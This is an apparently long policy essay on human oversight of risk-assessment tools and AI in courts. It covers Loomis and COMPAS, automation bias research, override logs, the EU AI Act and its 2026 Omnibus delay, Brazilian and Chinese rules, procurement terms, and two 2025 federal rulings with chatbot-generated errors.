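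The main criticism of the warnings is that a judge who reads them still doesn't know how to use the score. The Harvard Law Review's *State v. Loomis* (2017) points out that they do not mention how strong the criticisms of COMPAS are. ProPublica, a news organisation, had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were rated as future criminals nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend, though Northpointe disputed the analysis. If a Black defendant scores 8 out of 10, a judge who has read the warnings might treat the score as a 7 or a 4, or ignore it, and nothing in the report helps with that choice. The Harvard comment favours excluding secret tools or restricting their use until more studies exist.

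Loomis's sentencing also gives reason to doubt that warnings work. The judge had been warned against using the score to decide on prison, but still cited it when ruling out probation. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that he had given it "little or no weight", largely because he later said so. He may well have been right, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence without the reference to COMPAS. But no appeal court can check such a statement, and a judge who has seen the score may not know how much it influenced the decision either.

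### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green of the University of Michigan sees *Loomis* as one example of a much wider mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines, manuals and court rulings. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, fourteen require human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that all of them depend on people doing something they cannot do reliably.

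A government usually adopts a tool because it predicts better than its staff. It then asks the same staff to catch the tool's mistakes, which is harder than making a prediction. Green cites experiments in which people rejected accurate advice and accepted inaccurate advice. Automation bias persisted even after people were trained and told to check the machine. Explanations, a popular remedy, sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more. In simulated cases, a risk score also led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight relative to other considerations, often without noticing.

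Requiring oversight that doesn't work does harm, Green continues, because it makes a poor tool look safe and shifts the blame to whoever uses it. After Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man because of a false facial recognition match, all three companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The chief and the companies had chosen to use that system.

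Equivant, the developer of COMPAS, also presented the *Loomis* ruling as an endorsement. Its *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* quotes the condition that judges observe the limitations set by the court, but Equivant wrote in the headline that the court "Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing".

Green also finds a contradiction in the ruling. A score is supposed to improve sentences, which it can do only by changing some of them. If it may only accompany a sentence that the judge would have imposed anyway, there is no reason to show it. The court could reply that a score confirming the judge's view makes the judge more confident, but extra confidence that never changes a sentence is of little use to the defendant or the public.

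Green would shift the burden to the agency, which would have to justify a tool in writing before adopting it and show by experiment that people can oversee it, testing laypeople first and then practitioners. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. People would make decisions that need a lot of discretion, such as sentencing, without the tool unless rigorous research showed that it helped.

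But his evidence on overrides is more mixed than his conclusion suggests. He cites a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors. He also counts it as harmful when judges detain people whom a tool would release. Those detentions are mistakes only if the policy behind the recommendation set the right level of acceptable risk, and a judge may reasonably disagree that it did. His evidence that judges' overrides are harsher for Black defendants than for others with the same score is much harder to rebut.

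Another reply is that oversight need not depend on one person. Gaube and colleagues describe several layers, in which one person corrects individual outputs as they appear, another looks for patterns across many cases and can have the tool redesigned, and a compliance officer enforces the rules. This division is compatible with much of Green's argument but keeps a role for the judge. Courts can reasonably expect judges to catch errors that show up in the case file, such as Mims's missing jail time, but they need other people to look for errors in the tool, such as OxRec's swapped formulas.

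### What newer experiments add

Research since 2025 has found some ways to help overseers, but few of them clearly make people better at finding mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of people checking the work of AI agents. Participants missed small but important errors when they were shown a long display of every step. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. In a court, this could be worse than no improvement, because a more confident judge may check less carefully.

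The effect of an explanation depends on what it explains. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment on parole decisions in which explanations about fairness led to fairer decisions. This result is more encouraging than the studies Green cites, but deciding fairly and spotting wrong predictions are different goals, and a court would need to test for both.

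In workshops on overseeing an AI that graded student tests, most participants began by grading all the tests themselves and comparing the results. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) treats this as a misunderstanding of the overseer's role. Participants later proposed concentrating on critical cases, such as students the AI had failed by awarding too few points. But a judge's job is to do the whole task, because every defendant is owed a decision. The participants' proposal better suits a court administrator, who could send the cases closest to a cut-off to a second reader.

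### Recommendations as costly defaults

Better displays don't help a judge who sees the mistake but is afraid to act on it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model this situation by treating a recommendation as a default that is costly to reject. Their judge weighs two mistakes, detaining someone who would have stayed out of trouble and releasing someone who then offends or misses court. Without any fear of going against the advice, the judge releases the defendant when

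P(misconduct) ≤ cost of needless detention ÷ (cost of needless detention + cost of mistaken release)

If needless detention is a loss of 1 and mistaken release a loss of 3, the risk threshold for detention is 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25%. If the tool recommends detention and the judge expects an extra loss of 2 for a mistaken release against that advice, the threshold falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 3 + 2), or about 17%. Suppose the judge considers both the file and the advice and puts a defendant's risk at 20%. The judge would release the defendant under the first threshold but detain them under the second.

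The judge in this example has learned something in the courtroom that isn't in the tool's data, but fear of blame keeps the judge from using it. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings this loss is so large that any recommendation leads to worse decisions than none. One remedy is for the tool to make fewer recommendations of the kind that judges are afraid to override. Another is to let it answer "don't know" when it is unsure.

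The model assumes that judges weigh mistaken releases and mistaken detentions as society would, except that they also fear going against the advice. If judges already fear mistaken releases too much, as the evidence from Kentucky and Virginia suggests, a recommendation to release may still help. The model is therefore mainly an argument against recommendations to detain, which the PSA's own support programme now advises courts to leave out.

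### Choosing what the judge sees, and when

Showing only a score requires the judge to decide, and say, how much risk justifies detention. McLaughlin and Spiess's results also suggest that an explicit recommendation adds nothing for a judge who already has the full score, and may distort the decision. But judges may read a high score as a recommendation anyway, especially if it is labeled "high". A recommendation does let a legislature or court set one policy for everyone and answer for it in public. A court that uses one should identify who wrote the policy and keep the recommendation visibly separate from the prediction.

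Having judges record their own view before they see the advice is a promising remedy for anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list experiments showing that judges are prone to anchoring even without software. Green, who is sceptical of most remedies, reports that asking people for a preliminary decision can improve how they work with algorithms. However, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also list confirmation bias among judges' weaknesses, so a judge may become attached to the first view and look for support for it. The extra step also takes time, but in a bail hearing a one-line note such as "release with weekly check-ins, steady job" might be enough, and it would show afterwards whether the advice changed anything.

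Many courts ask for reasons only when a judge rejects the advice. This discourages careless overrides and produces a useful record, but it also makes following the advice easier, even when the advice is wrong. Asking for reasons in every case removes that difference. Reasons also matter to the person affected, because a defendant who hears only that the score was high has no sign that the judge listened. Peluso Lopes (2025), in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, summarises research showing that people accept unfavourable rulings more readily when they think the procedure was fair, and that being heard is a large part of this. Busy judges may paste in standard phrases, but courts could reduce that risk by asking for one fact from the case that the tool didn't take into account, or a statement that the judge looked for one and found none.

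Showing uncertainty would help with the problem in *Loomis*, where the judge saw bars on a chart but not how often people with those scores reoffend. A judge can weigh "Of 100 people with this score in this county, about 32 were arrested again" more easily than "high risk", and a court could add the number of local cases behind the figure. This requires a local validation study, which Wisconsin did not have. Even with such a study, openness about the tool may increase trust in it more than understanding of it, so a court should test the wording on judges before using it.

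One option is to withhold the tool's advice when its score is middling. McLaughlin and Spiess show that this can improve decisions even though it gives the judge less information. In one of their examples, the tool and the judge each have a signal between 0 and 1 about a person, and the chance of misconduct is the average of the two. A mistaken release and a mistaken detention each carry a loss of 1, so the best rule is to release people whose chance of misconduct is at most 50%. If the tool's signal is 0.55, the judge should release the person when the judge's signal is at most 0.45. But if a mistaken release against the advice carries an extra loss of 0.5, a judge who sees the score releases the person only when the judge's signal is at most 0.25. If the score is withheld, the judge assumes it is in the middle of the hidden range and uses a threshold of 0.5, which is slightly too lenient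 but much closer to the best rule.

For scores just below the middle, hiding the information makes decisions a little worse, so the hidden range has to be narrow. Someone also has to choose that range, and a defendant might object if the court withholds a score that could have helped. Pennsylvania's sentencing tool is a warning against hiding too much, since it hid every score and most of the judges interviewed ignored it.

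### Article 14 as a design standard

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

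OxRec would have struggled to meet this standard, since officers had no way to interpret its result or notice the malfunction. A secret formula like COMPAS's raises a similar doubt about whether a judge can interpret the score.

The article covers information and the power to reject the advice, but does not mention time or penalties. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls oversight "an organisational design problem before it is an interface one". A developer cannot give a judge longer hearings or protection from hostile press coverage, so the court administrator has to. The Act's separate duties for users of AI address part of this.

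Automation bias is the weakest point. A developer might add an on-screen warning against relying too heavily on the score and argue that judges are now aware of the danger. After *Loomis*, there is little reason to expect much from such a warning. The word "effectively" in Article 14 supports a stricter reading, especially if effectiveness means reducing the likelihood and severity of harm, as Gaube and colleagues interpret it. Article 14 does not expressly require a trial with judges, but it is hard to see how a developer could show such a reduction without one.

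### Reading an override log

Courts that want to check whether judges really decide often start by counting overrides. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with a tool like COMPAS in about 10% of cases. Green notes that under some European guidance, a decision may count as fully automated if people agree with the machine too often. But courts can learn very little from the rate alone. In an invented example, judges in each of two courts see advice in 1,000 cases and override it in 50, or 5%. Experienced judges then reread the files without seeing the advice or the ruling, and mark the advice as faulty if it rests on a wrong fact or misses an important one.

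| | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with advice | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Overrides | 50 | 50 |
| Cases with faulty advice | 50 | 200 |
| Faulty advice overridden | 40 | 10 |
| Sound advice overridden | 10 | 40 |
| Faulty advice followed | 10 | 190 |
| Agreement in other cases, where the judge did not see the advice | 93% | 70% |

Court A has an accurate tool and attentive judges, who overrode 80% of the faulty advice and about 1% of the sound advice. Court B's judges overrode 5% of each. Their overrides were unrelated to whether the advice was wrong, as one would expect if they didn't check it or reacted to something irrelevant, such as a notorious charge. An administrator who saw only the first two rows could not tell the courts apart. A 10% override target would not help either, because Court B's judges could meet it by overriding at random.

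The last row comes from a separate set of cases in which the court withheld the advice at random, as the trials in Dane County and Utah did. It shows how often the judges would have agreed anyway. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who follows the advice because it is the advice in a share J of cases and otherwise decides independently. If the independent decisions match the advice at a rate a, then

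agreement = J + (1 − J) × a

Both courts have 95% agreement. In Court A, where a is 93%, J is about 29%. In Court B, where a is 70%, J is about 83%. The same calculation for Dane County, where agreement rose from 70% to 75.5%, gives about 18%. These figures are rough because the formula assumes that judges are equally ready to follow the advice in easy and hard cases. The distinction also matters when interpreting experiments. The parole study on fairness explanations measures automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, but some of that agreement may have reflected good judgment.

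A useful log would therefore record the judge's view before the advice, the advice itself, the final decision, the reason for it, and how long the judge had the file open. Time is weak evidence on its own, since an experienced judge can read a short record quickly. Reviewers could reread a random sample instead of every file, as long as the sample includes cases where the judge followed the advice. Most of Court B's problem lies in those cases, and a log of overrides alone would miss all 190 of them.

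Later arrests and missed court dates can show whether released defendants did as well as the tool predicted, but not what detained defendants would have done. Reviewers may share the judges' blind spots, and they should not mark advice as faulty just because they would have tolerated more or less risk. If a court publishes override rates from the log by name, a judge with an unusual rate may start following the advice to avoid attention. The court would do better to use the figures first to find faults in the tool and in the hearing schedule.

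## Putting the duties of developers, court administrators and regulators in writing

An override log can expose a fault in a tool, but somebody then has to repair it, warn the judges who relied on the tool and find the people affected. Nobody below the boards of the three Dutch probation organisations was responsible for the tool OxRec. Laws, court policies and contracts can assign these duties in advance. The texts courts now use all leave the decision to the judge, but the duties they set for everyone else vary widely.

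### Choosing not to adopt a tool

A court that does not use decision aids needs no rules for them, and France's highest court for civil and criminal cases has so far taken this course. In 2024 its leaders set up a working group, which asked all the court's judges and its registry staff where AI might help. The Cour de cassation (2025) reported that the judges did not ask for help with decisions, partly because they are specialists in their fields and in the technique of reviewing judgments. The group therefore left decision aids out of its detailed analysis. It also warned that they would raise major ethical and legal questions in a court of last resort, probably more acute than in lower courts.

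The group's result does not show that decision aids are unacceptable. Judges who review points of law have different needs from a judge with five minutes for each bail hearing, so other courts could borrow the group's method more safely than its result. The group began with what staff needed, asked whether something other than AI would do, and found that many requests were really for better ordinary software. It then scored the remaining ideas from 0 to 3 on criteria such as their effect on fundamental rights, the time they would save and the data available, giving priority to the ethical criteria. Pennsylvania worked in the opposite order. Its legislature first required a sentencing tool, and most of the judges Pruss later interviewed had no use for it.

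The main argument for adopting AI is workload. The French group called the courts' shortage of resources unprecedented and expected the courts' public database to grow by nearly a million decisions a year, far too many for people to search for conflicting rulings. Brazil's courts have roughly 80 million pending cases. Workloads of this size are a reason to use tools that sort, search and transcribe. A report for France's Ministère de la Justice proposes three years of practical projects and sets "predictive justice" aside, except to show its limits and counter its harmful effects.

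Workload is a weaker argument for software that predicts or recommends. The better argument comes from the New York simulations, in which an algorithm could have kept crime steady with far fewer people in jail. If such a tool works on local cases, a court that refuses it is keeping some people in jail needlessly.

Refusing official tools does not keep AI out of a court either. Meneceur (2025), in *La transformation numérique de la justice*, describes French court staff who discreetly use commercial software to cope with their workload. If a court simply refuses, its judges may end up using tools that nobody has tested. A written refusal should therefore name the uses it covers and set a date for reconsidering them. A pilot can supply the evidence for that review. Meneceur recalls that the appeal court in Rennes tried Predictice, a commercial tool for analysing past rulings, and found it disappointing.

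### Which court tools are high-risk in the EU

Under the EU AI Act, a developer's and a court's duties depend on what the system is for. The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts (European Union, 2024). The high-risk list also covers tools that law enforcement bodies use to assess the risk of reoffending, which may include some probation tools. Systems for purely ancillary work, such as removing names from judgments, are not high-risk because they do not affect individual cases. The Act's preamble adds that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity".

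A listed system can also escape the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk to people's rights and does one of the following:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a person's assessment without proper review.
- It prepares material for a later assessment.

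The Cour de cassation provisionally classified the AI uses it was considering by risk. Software that drafts text or analyses rulings statistically seemed high-risk, but transcription, translation, email sorting and search engines that only list legal texts did not. It also placed summaries outside the high-risk class, except those of documents from a case. Overall, it expected most of the judicial uses it had considered to fall outside that class.

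The exception for preparatory work is the most open to abuse. The developer makes the first classification and benefits from lighter duties, so it could call a case summary preparatory even though an omission from the summary can keep a fact from the judge. Risk scores are easier to classify because the exceptions never apply to listed systems that profile people. A score is therefore high-risk as long as the software counts as AI, which is disputed for simple statistical tools such as OxRec.

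A developer that relies on an exception must document its reasons and enter the system in a public EU register. In July 2026 legislators shortened the entry, which must still name the exception but no longer has to summarise the grounds for it. National authorities can ask for the full assessment, but a defence lawyer who wants to challenge the classification now has less information to start from.

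### What the Act asks of developers and courts

The developer, or provider, of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test it, and use data suited to the place and people it is meant for. OxRec's developer would have had to justify using weights derived from Swedish data. The technical documentation must cover the main design choices, what the system optimises for and how it classifies people, and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The developer must keep these documents for ten years. It must also build in automatic logs, monitor the system after launch, correct faults, and tell the courts that use the system if it no longer meets the requirements.

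Developers of court tools check their own compliance, and no outside body has to approve the system beforehand. The first person to read the documentation critically may therefore be an inspector, after a failure. In the Dutch case, inspectors found the swapped formulas seven years after the launch.

The court administrator, or deployer, must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority for it, and make sure the data it enters are relevant. It must monitor the system, suspend it when it appears to endanger people's rights, and warn the developer and the regulator. It must also tell people when a high-risk system is being used to help make decisions about them, although special rules apply in law enforcement.

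Before they start using a system, public bodies must also assess its effect on fundamental rights, as the Council of the European Union (2024) notes in its summary of the Act. The assessment describes who may suffer harm, how people will oversee the system, and what the body will do if the harm occurs. Courts may now reuse parts of an existing data protection assessment. This would have helped the Dutch probation organisations little, since theirs contained nothing about algorithms.

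A public body can be both developer and deployer. Under the Act, anyone who has a system developed and puts it into service under their own name is its provider. If OxRec is AI, the probation organisations are probably providers, because they ran their own version of the Oxford formula.

The Cour de cassation also expects to be a provider, because it prefers to build its own tools. Its in-house team has built software that removes names from judgments and routes appeals to the right chamber. The court considers this cheaper than hiring contractors, and thinks control of the data and servers protects its independence. The drawback is that one institution writes the tool, certifies it and uses it, and might later hear an appeal about it. The working group proposed a committee to follow each tool from the first idea to its possible abandonment, but the committee's members would come from the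 court.

### The dates in force

As of December 2026, none of these high-risk duties applies. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and postponed them. Its stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

The new compliance date for court systems is 2 December 2027. A system already in service by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The exemption applies to a type and model rather than to each installation, so a court could install a tool with an unchanged 2027 design in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply.

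This gives courts a reason to keep outdated weights, because a court that updates an old tool's weights after December 2027 may lose the exemption. The Dutch probation service faces a similar choice with OxRec. If it restarts the tool before the deadline, it probably has until 2030 to comply. If it waits, or redesigns the tool later, the full duties could apply at once.

Some rules already apply. The Act bans predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Developers and deployers must support their staff's understanding of AI, although the Omnibus weakened this duty and they do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The Omnibus also allows deployers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect discrimination. An agency that wants to test a variable such as OxRec's neighbourhood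 score now has a clearer legal basis, but the Omnibus does not require the test.

### Supervising courts without steering judges

Somebody outside the court has to enforce these duties, but an official with power over a court's software might also gain influence over its rulings. The Act gives the task to a national data protection authority or a body with similar independence, and forbids it to interfere with judges acting in their judicial capacity. The Omnibus expanded the powers of the European Commission's AI Office over systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, but it excluded systems for the administration of justice, which national authorities still oversee. As of April 2025, France had not yet named its authority for the courts.

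The authority may read the documentation, test the software and order a correction. If other evidence is not enough, it may also ask for the source code, which was needed to find OxRec's errors. It may not ask a judge why she followed a score. Choices about how a court uses the tool, such as whether judges see the score before they read the file, fall between these powers and that limit.

A data protection case suggests that courts may have wide protection from regulatory oversight. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that a Dutch court was acting in its judicial capacity even when it let journalists see case documents. If judges read the AI Act in the same way, the authority may have little say over how courts use a tool. A probation service is not a court and has no such protection. The authority could then examine the advice until it reaches the judge, but only a higher court could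 examine how the judge used it.

### Brazil's council of courts

Brazil leaves supervision to the judiciary. The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the administration of the courts, sets the rules, and its *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) covers how courts develop, use and govern AI. It is stricter than the EU in one respect, because it bans tools that evaluate people's traits or behaviour to predict crime or reoffending for use in the reasoning of a ruling. A Brazilian judge could probably not rely on a PSA or OxRec score at all.

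The resolution sorts other uses by risk. CNJ's *Anexo da Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) lists identifying behavioural profiles and weighing evidence in contested cases among the high-risk uses. Courts must assess the impact of such tools before using them. Drafting text for rulings counts as low-risk if the judge supervises it and completes the final version, whereas the Cour de cassation expects drafting software to be classed as high-risk in Europe. The Brazilian classification assumes that the judge actually examines the draft.

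A 15-member national committee can revise the risk classes and assess commercial tools, according to the regional news site Itabira Online. It includes representatives of the bar, the prosecution service and the public defenders, so lawyers who see the effects of a tool help supervise it. But Brazilian judges are independent of the National Council of Justice, and Ramos (2026) examines how far the council's resolutions can bind them in *Resolução n. 615/2025 do Conselho Nacional de Justiça sobre Inteligência Artificial*. A council can forbid courts to buy a product more easily than it can tell a judge how much weight to give the output.

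### China's alerts for unusual judgments

In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI in the courts, under which AI may not replace the judge, however advanced the technology becomes. AI output is for reference only, and whoever decides the case bears the judicial responsibility. Judges may decline AI assistance or stop using it at any time. Their responsibility is heavy because, since 2015, Chinese judges have been accountable for life for the quality of their cases.

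The same opinion promotes software that warns when a judgment deviates from those in similar cases. It might compare a theft sentence with earlier ones for similar amounts and criminal records, then flag the new sentence if it falls outside the usual range. A good argument for this is that defendants should not get very different sentences because they drew different judges, and that an unusual sentence can be a sign of corruption.

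But the alerts are part of court management, so a judge who declines the tool's help may still set one off. The judge then faces scrutiny for departing from the usual sentence but not for following it, even when it is wrong for the case. McLaughlin and Spiess's model predicts that a cautious judge in that position will follow the usual sentence. The pressure depends on what managers do with the alerts. There may be very little if a colleague reads the judge's reasons and closes the matter, but if alerts count in promotions, judges have a strong reason not to disagree, even though they are formally free to do so.

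European rules on similar software differ. The AI Act can exempt such software from its high-risk duties when it does not influence decisions without proper human review. In 2019, France made it a crime to reuse judges' identities to analyse, compare or predict how they decide.

### What "the judge remains responsible" leaves open

UNESCO published guidelines for courts in December 2025. The Cour de cassation had already treated the draft as a reference. The guidelines are not binding, but they address court organisations separately from individual judges. This is useful because a judge can question a score but cannot commission a validation study or change a supplier's contract.

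The table compares how the four texts deal with five tasks that a judge can't perform alone.

| Task | EU AI Act | Brazil | China | UNESCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Developer tests the tool; no separate local study by the court | Court assesses high-risk tools | Tools must be testable, but no particular tester is named | Court should check reliability |
| Cut-offs | Developer documents its own | No reoffending scores in rulings; otherwise open | Open | Open |
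| Updates | Developer reassesses after a substantial change | Court monitors the tool | Open | Court should monitor the tool |
| Error notices | Developer, court and regulator warn one another | Courts report incidents to the national body | Open | No fixed chain of notice |
| Past cases | Open | Open | Open | Open |

Even the EU's detailed duties leave gaps that would have mattered in the cases so far. A developer must document its own cut-offs, but nobody has to justify a local release policy like the one behind Lamonte Mims's release. A legislature or court should set such policies publicly.

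The Act requires too few people to be told about errors. A developer who finds a fault must tell the court administrator, and an administrator who finds one must tell the developer and the regulator. No one has to tell a judge who has already relied on the score, or the person who went to prison. The closest provision to a duty to correct past cases is the fundamental rights assessment, in which a public body must describe what it will do if harm occurs. A court could use the assessment to promise to rerun all affected scores and notify the lawyers, but it could also promise only to handle complaints, which is of little use to people who don't know about the error.

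### Contract terms that decide who can answer later

A court can fill many of these gaps when it buys a tool, because a supplier that wants the contract has a reason to accept terms it would resist later. Several of them would have changed the course of the cases above:

- Defendants and their lawyers can see the answers on the form, the points or weights, and the calculation. Mims's error was in the answers.
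- Independent auditors can read the code and its version history, and can publish their findings. OxRec's documentation was right while its code was wrong.
- Somebody other than the supplier tests the tool on local cases before launch and at fixed intervals, with the cost included in the price.
- The court keeps each input, output and software version for as long as anyone can challenge the ruling.
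- The supplier announces every change in advance and reports how many recent results it would alter. The court can refuse the change.
- The supplier reports errors within days, with the versions and dates affected.
- The court can stop using the tool at once without a penalty, and has a tested way of working without it.
- If the contract ends or the supplier fails, the court keeps its records in a form that other software can read.

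The legal minimum is too low for courts. For example, the Act requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The probation service used OxRec for about seven years before the inspectors warned about it. If the service had completed 43,500 assessments in each of those years and kept logs for six months, it could have rerun only about 22,000 of its more than 300,000 assessments, or 7%. A person serving four years because of an early score would have had no log to check.

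Courts should also practise working without the tool before an emergency, so that fear of disruption does not delay pausing it, as happened with OxRec.

An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover the other's losses. Courts would like suppliers to cover everything that goes wrong. Suppliers reply that they can't insure against a clerk who enters the wrong age, and a foundation that gives its tool away has no income from it to cover the risk. It is sensible for each party to pay for what it controls, so a supplier would pay for faults in its formula or code, and a court for wrong entries and its own changes to the tool. Even a generous indemnity only moves money between institutions and doesn't give an injured person a claim. Product liability law may also place the loss elsewhere.

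Under the Omnibus, if a customer turns a supplier's system into a high-risk one, the supplier must cooperate with that customer, disclose known weaknesses and allow testing, or face a fine. This duty does not apply if the supplier has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A court that builds a sentencing aid on such a product takes on all the duties of a provider without a right to the information it needs to fulfil them. The court should settle its access to that information before it writes any code.

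### Trade secrets

Suppliers most often resist the terms on access, and they have some good reasons. A competitor could copy a published formula that took years of research. If a tool relies on interview answers, defendants could learn which ones lower the score. If every buyer demands the code, a small market may be left with few suppliers. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted secret weights partly because Loomis could check his own answers.

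That reasoning is wrong because the right to correct an answer is of little use to someone who cannot prove that the correction matters. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, found a wrong answer on his COMPAS form after a parole board refused to release him in 2016. Because the weights were secret, he could not show how much the answer had raised his score.

The commercial argument for secrecy is also weaker for simple tools than for complex ones. Courts use the PSA even though its points are public, and if COMPAS is also close to a weighted sum, secrecy may protect less ingenuity than the supplier suggests. Defendants also can't change their age or past convictions to get a better score. Copying is a more serious worry for a large model that is expensive to train, but a defence lawyer would learn very little from its weights and would benefit more from permission to test it with altered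 inputs.

Courts can protect both interests. Rebecca Wexler, an American law professor, argued in 2018 that criminal courts should not recognise a special privilege for trade secrets, because a judge can order lawyers and experts to keep what they see confidential. In a 2025 case about an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company that invokes a trade secret must show the information to the court or the data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's right to an explanation. Criminal cases come under separate data rules, so the ruling may not apply to them directly.

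Idaho went further in 2019 with a law requiring suppliers of pretrial risk tools to open the data and records behind those tools to public inspection. Defendants can review the calculation of their own score, and nobody can invoke a trade secret to block disclosure in a criminal case. This seems the right default for tools that help decide whether someone goes to jail, since defendants cannot choose another court and suppliers that cannot accept the rules can sell to other customers.

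### Duties by party

The table lists the main duties in the AI Act and, in italics, those that a legislature or court would have to add.

| Party | Before use | During use | After an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | *Decides which predictions courts may use and who sets the cut-offs* | *Reviews the cut-offs in public* | *Gives affected people a way to reopen their cases* |
| Regulator | Explains which tools are high-risk | Inspects documents and software | Orders a correction or withdrawal, *and checks that past cases have been reviewed* |
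| Developer | Tests and documents the tool | Monitors its performance *and announces every change* | Corrects the fault and tells the court, *with the versions and dates affected* |
| Court administrator | Assesses the effect on rights, *validates the tool locally and names one person in charge* | Trains staff, keeps logs and suspends the tool if necessary | Warns the developer and regulator, *tells judges, defendants and lawyers, and reruns past scores* |
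| Judge | *Learns what the tool predicts and where it has been tested* | Oversees the output, decides *and records the reasons* | *Reconsiders affected rulings where the law allows* |

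## When judges and their staff use general-purpose chatbots

Validation studies and contract terms help only when a court has chosen a tool. A law clerk who opens ChatGPT in a browser bypasses both. The developer built the product for the general public and has no agreement with the court about errors or updates. The court administrator may not know that anyone is using it. The judge may not know either, because the text looks like the clerk's own work.

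Chatbots also make different mistakes from risk tools. When a risk tool gives a wrong number, investigators can trace it through the form or the code, as they did with Lamonte Mims's score and with OxRec. Chatbots sometimes produce hallucinations, which are invented facts, quotations and court rulings that look just like real ones. If the clerk used a private account, the court may have no record of the question or the answer.

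### Two faulty rulings in 2025

On July 20, 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal trial judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law that restricted diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. His order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties to the case, misquoted the law, and made claims the court record did not support. MeriTalk reported that it also cited declarations, which are sworn written statements, from four people unconnected to the case. The state's lawyers asked him to correct the order, and he replaced it three days later. At first he refused to explain the errors and called them "clerical", according to Mississippi Today's *Federal judge in Mississippi admits staff used AI to draft inaccurate order* (2025).

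Julien Neals, a federal trial judge in New Jersey, had issued a faulty ruling three weeks before Wingate's, in a lawsuit by shareholders of the drug company CorMedix. On July 22, the company's lawyers sent him a list of errors, which Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, later summarised in a letter to the judge. According to Grassley (2025), the ruling attributed remarks to the defendants that they said they had never made, included quotations that did not appear in the decisions it cited, and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. Neals withdrew the ruling, but shareholders in a related lawsuit had already cited it as precedent, Above the Law reported. His corrected opinion in late August reached the same result, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* (2025).

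As in *Loomis*, outsiders cannot check whether the errors were harmless, even though the result stayed the same. The false quotations may not have affected the decision, or Neals may have settled on the outcome and then needed other support for it.

The public learned how the errors arose only after Grassley wrote to both judges in October. Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone, which broke the policies of both the chambers and the law school. Wingate (2025) wrote that one of his law clerks had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the case file.

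Both judges said every draft was supposed to go through several levels of review, including software that checks citations. Clerks were supposed to verify the software's work because it also uses AI. In both accounts, someone put an early draft on the docket, the court's official record of the case, before any of these checks were done.

Neals's account does not fully explain the errors. Legal research turns up statutes and earlier rulings, but some of the errors were remarks attributed to the defendants, which would normally come from the complaint or the evidence. The intern may have asked ChatGPT about the facts as well as the law, or somebody may have misquoted the file without using AI.

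### What the judges accepted and what they left out

Neals called the release of the draft "human error" and wrote that he takes his responsibility for accurate rulings most seriously. Wingate blamed "a lapse in human oversight" and wrote that it was his job to ensure the veracity of the cases he cites. Both accepted a general duty to prevent such errors, but their accounts of what went wrong are mostly about other people. Neither said who had put the draft on the docket or whether he had read it himself, so it is hard to tell how much blame each deserves.

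Neals also described the experience as "unforeseeable", which would lessen his blame if true. But he already had a rule against using generative AI for research and drafting, so he had evidently foreseen that it could cause trouble. He may not have expected that an intern would ignore the rule and that the draft would then escape review.

The two letters, written a day apart, also share several passages almost word for word. Both include the sentence "It was a draft that should have never been docketed." The judges sent their letters to the same office for forwarding to Grassley, so they may have worked from common wording. The overlap makes the letters less convincing as each judge's own explanation, though it doesn't make either account false.

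Bruce Green, who directs a law and ethics centre at Fordham University, doubted the explanation that the drafts were released by accident. In a news report copied in the AI Incident Database, he asked whether it was "just an incredible coincidence" that both drafts misused AI. It may be less of a coincidence than it sounds. If a court releases an unchecked draft that happens to be sound, nobody notices, so the public hears mainly about drafts with glaring errors. This would make the judges' explanation more plausible, but it also implies that courts may have released other unchecked drafts without anyone noticing.

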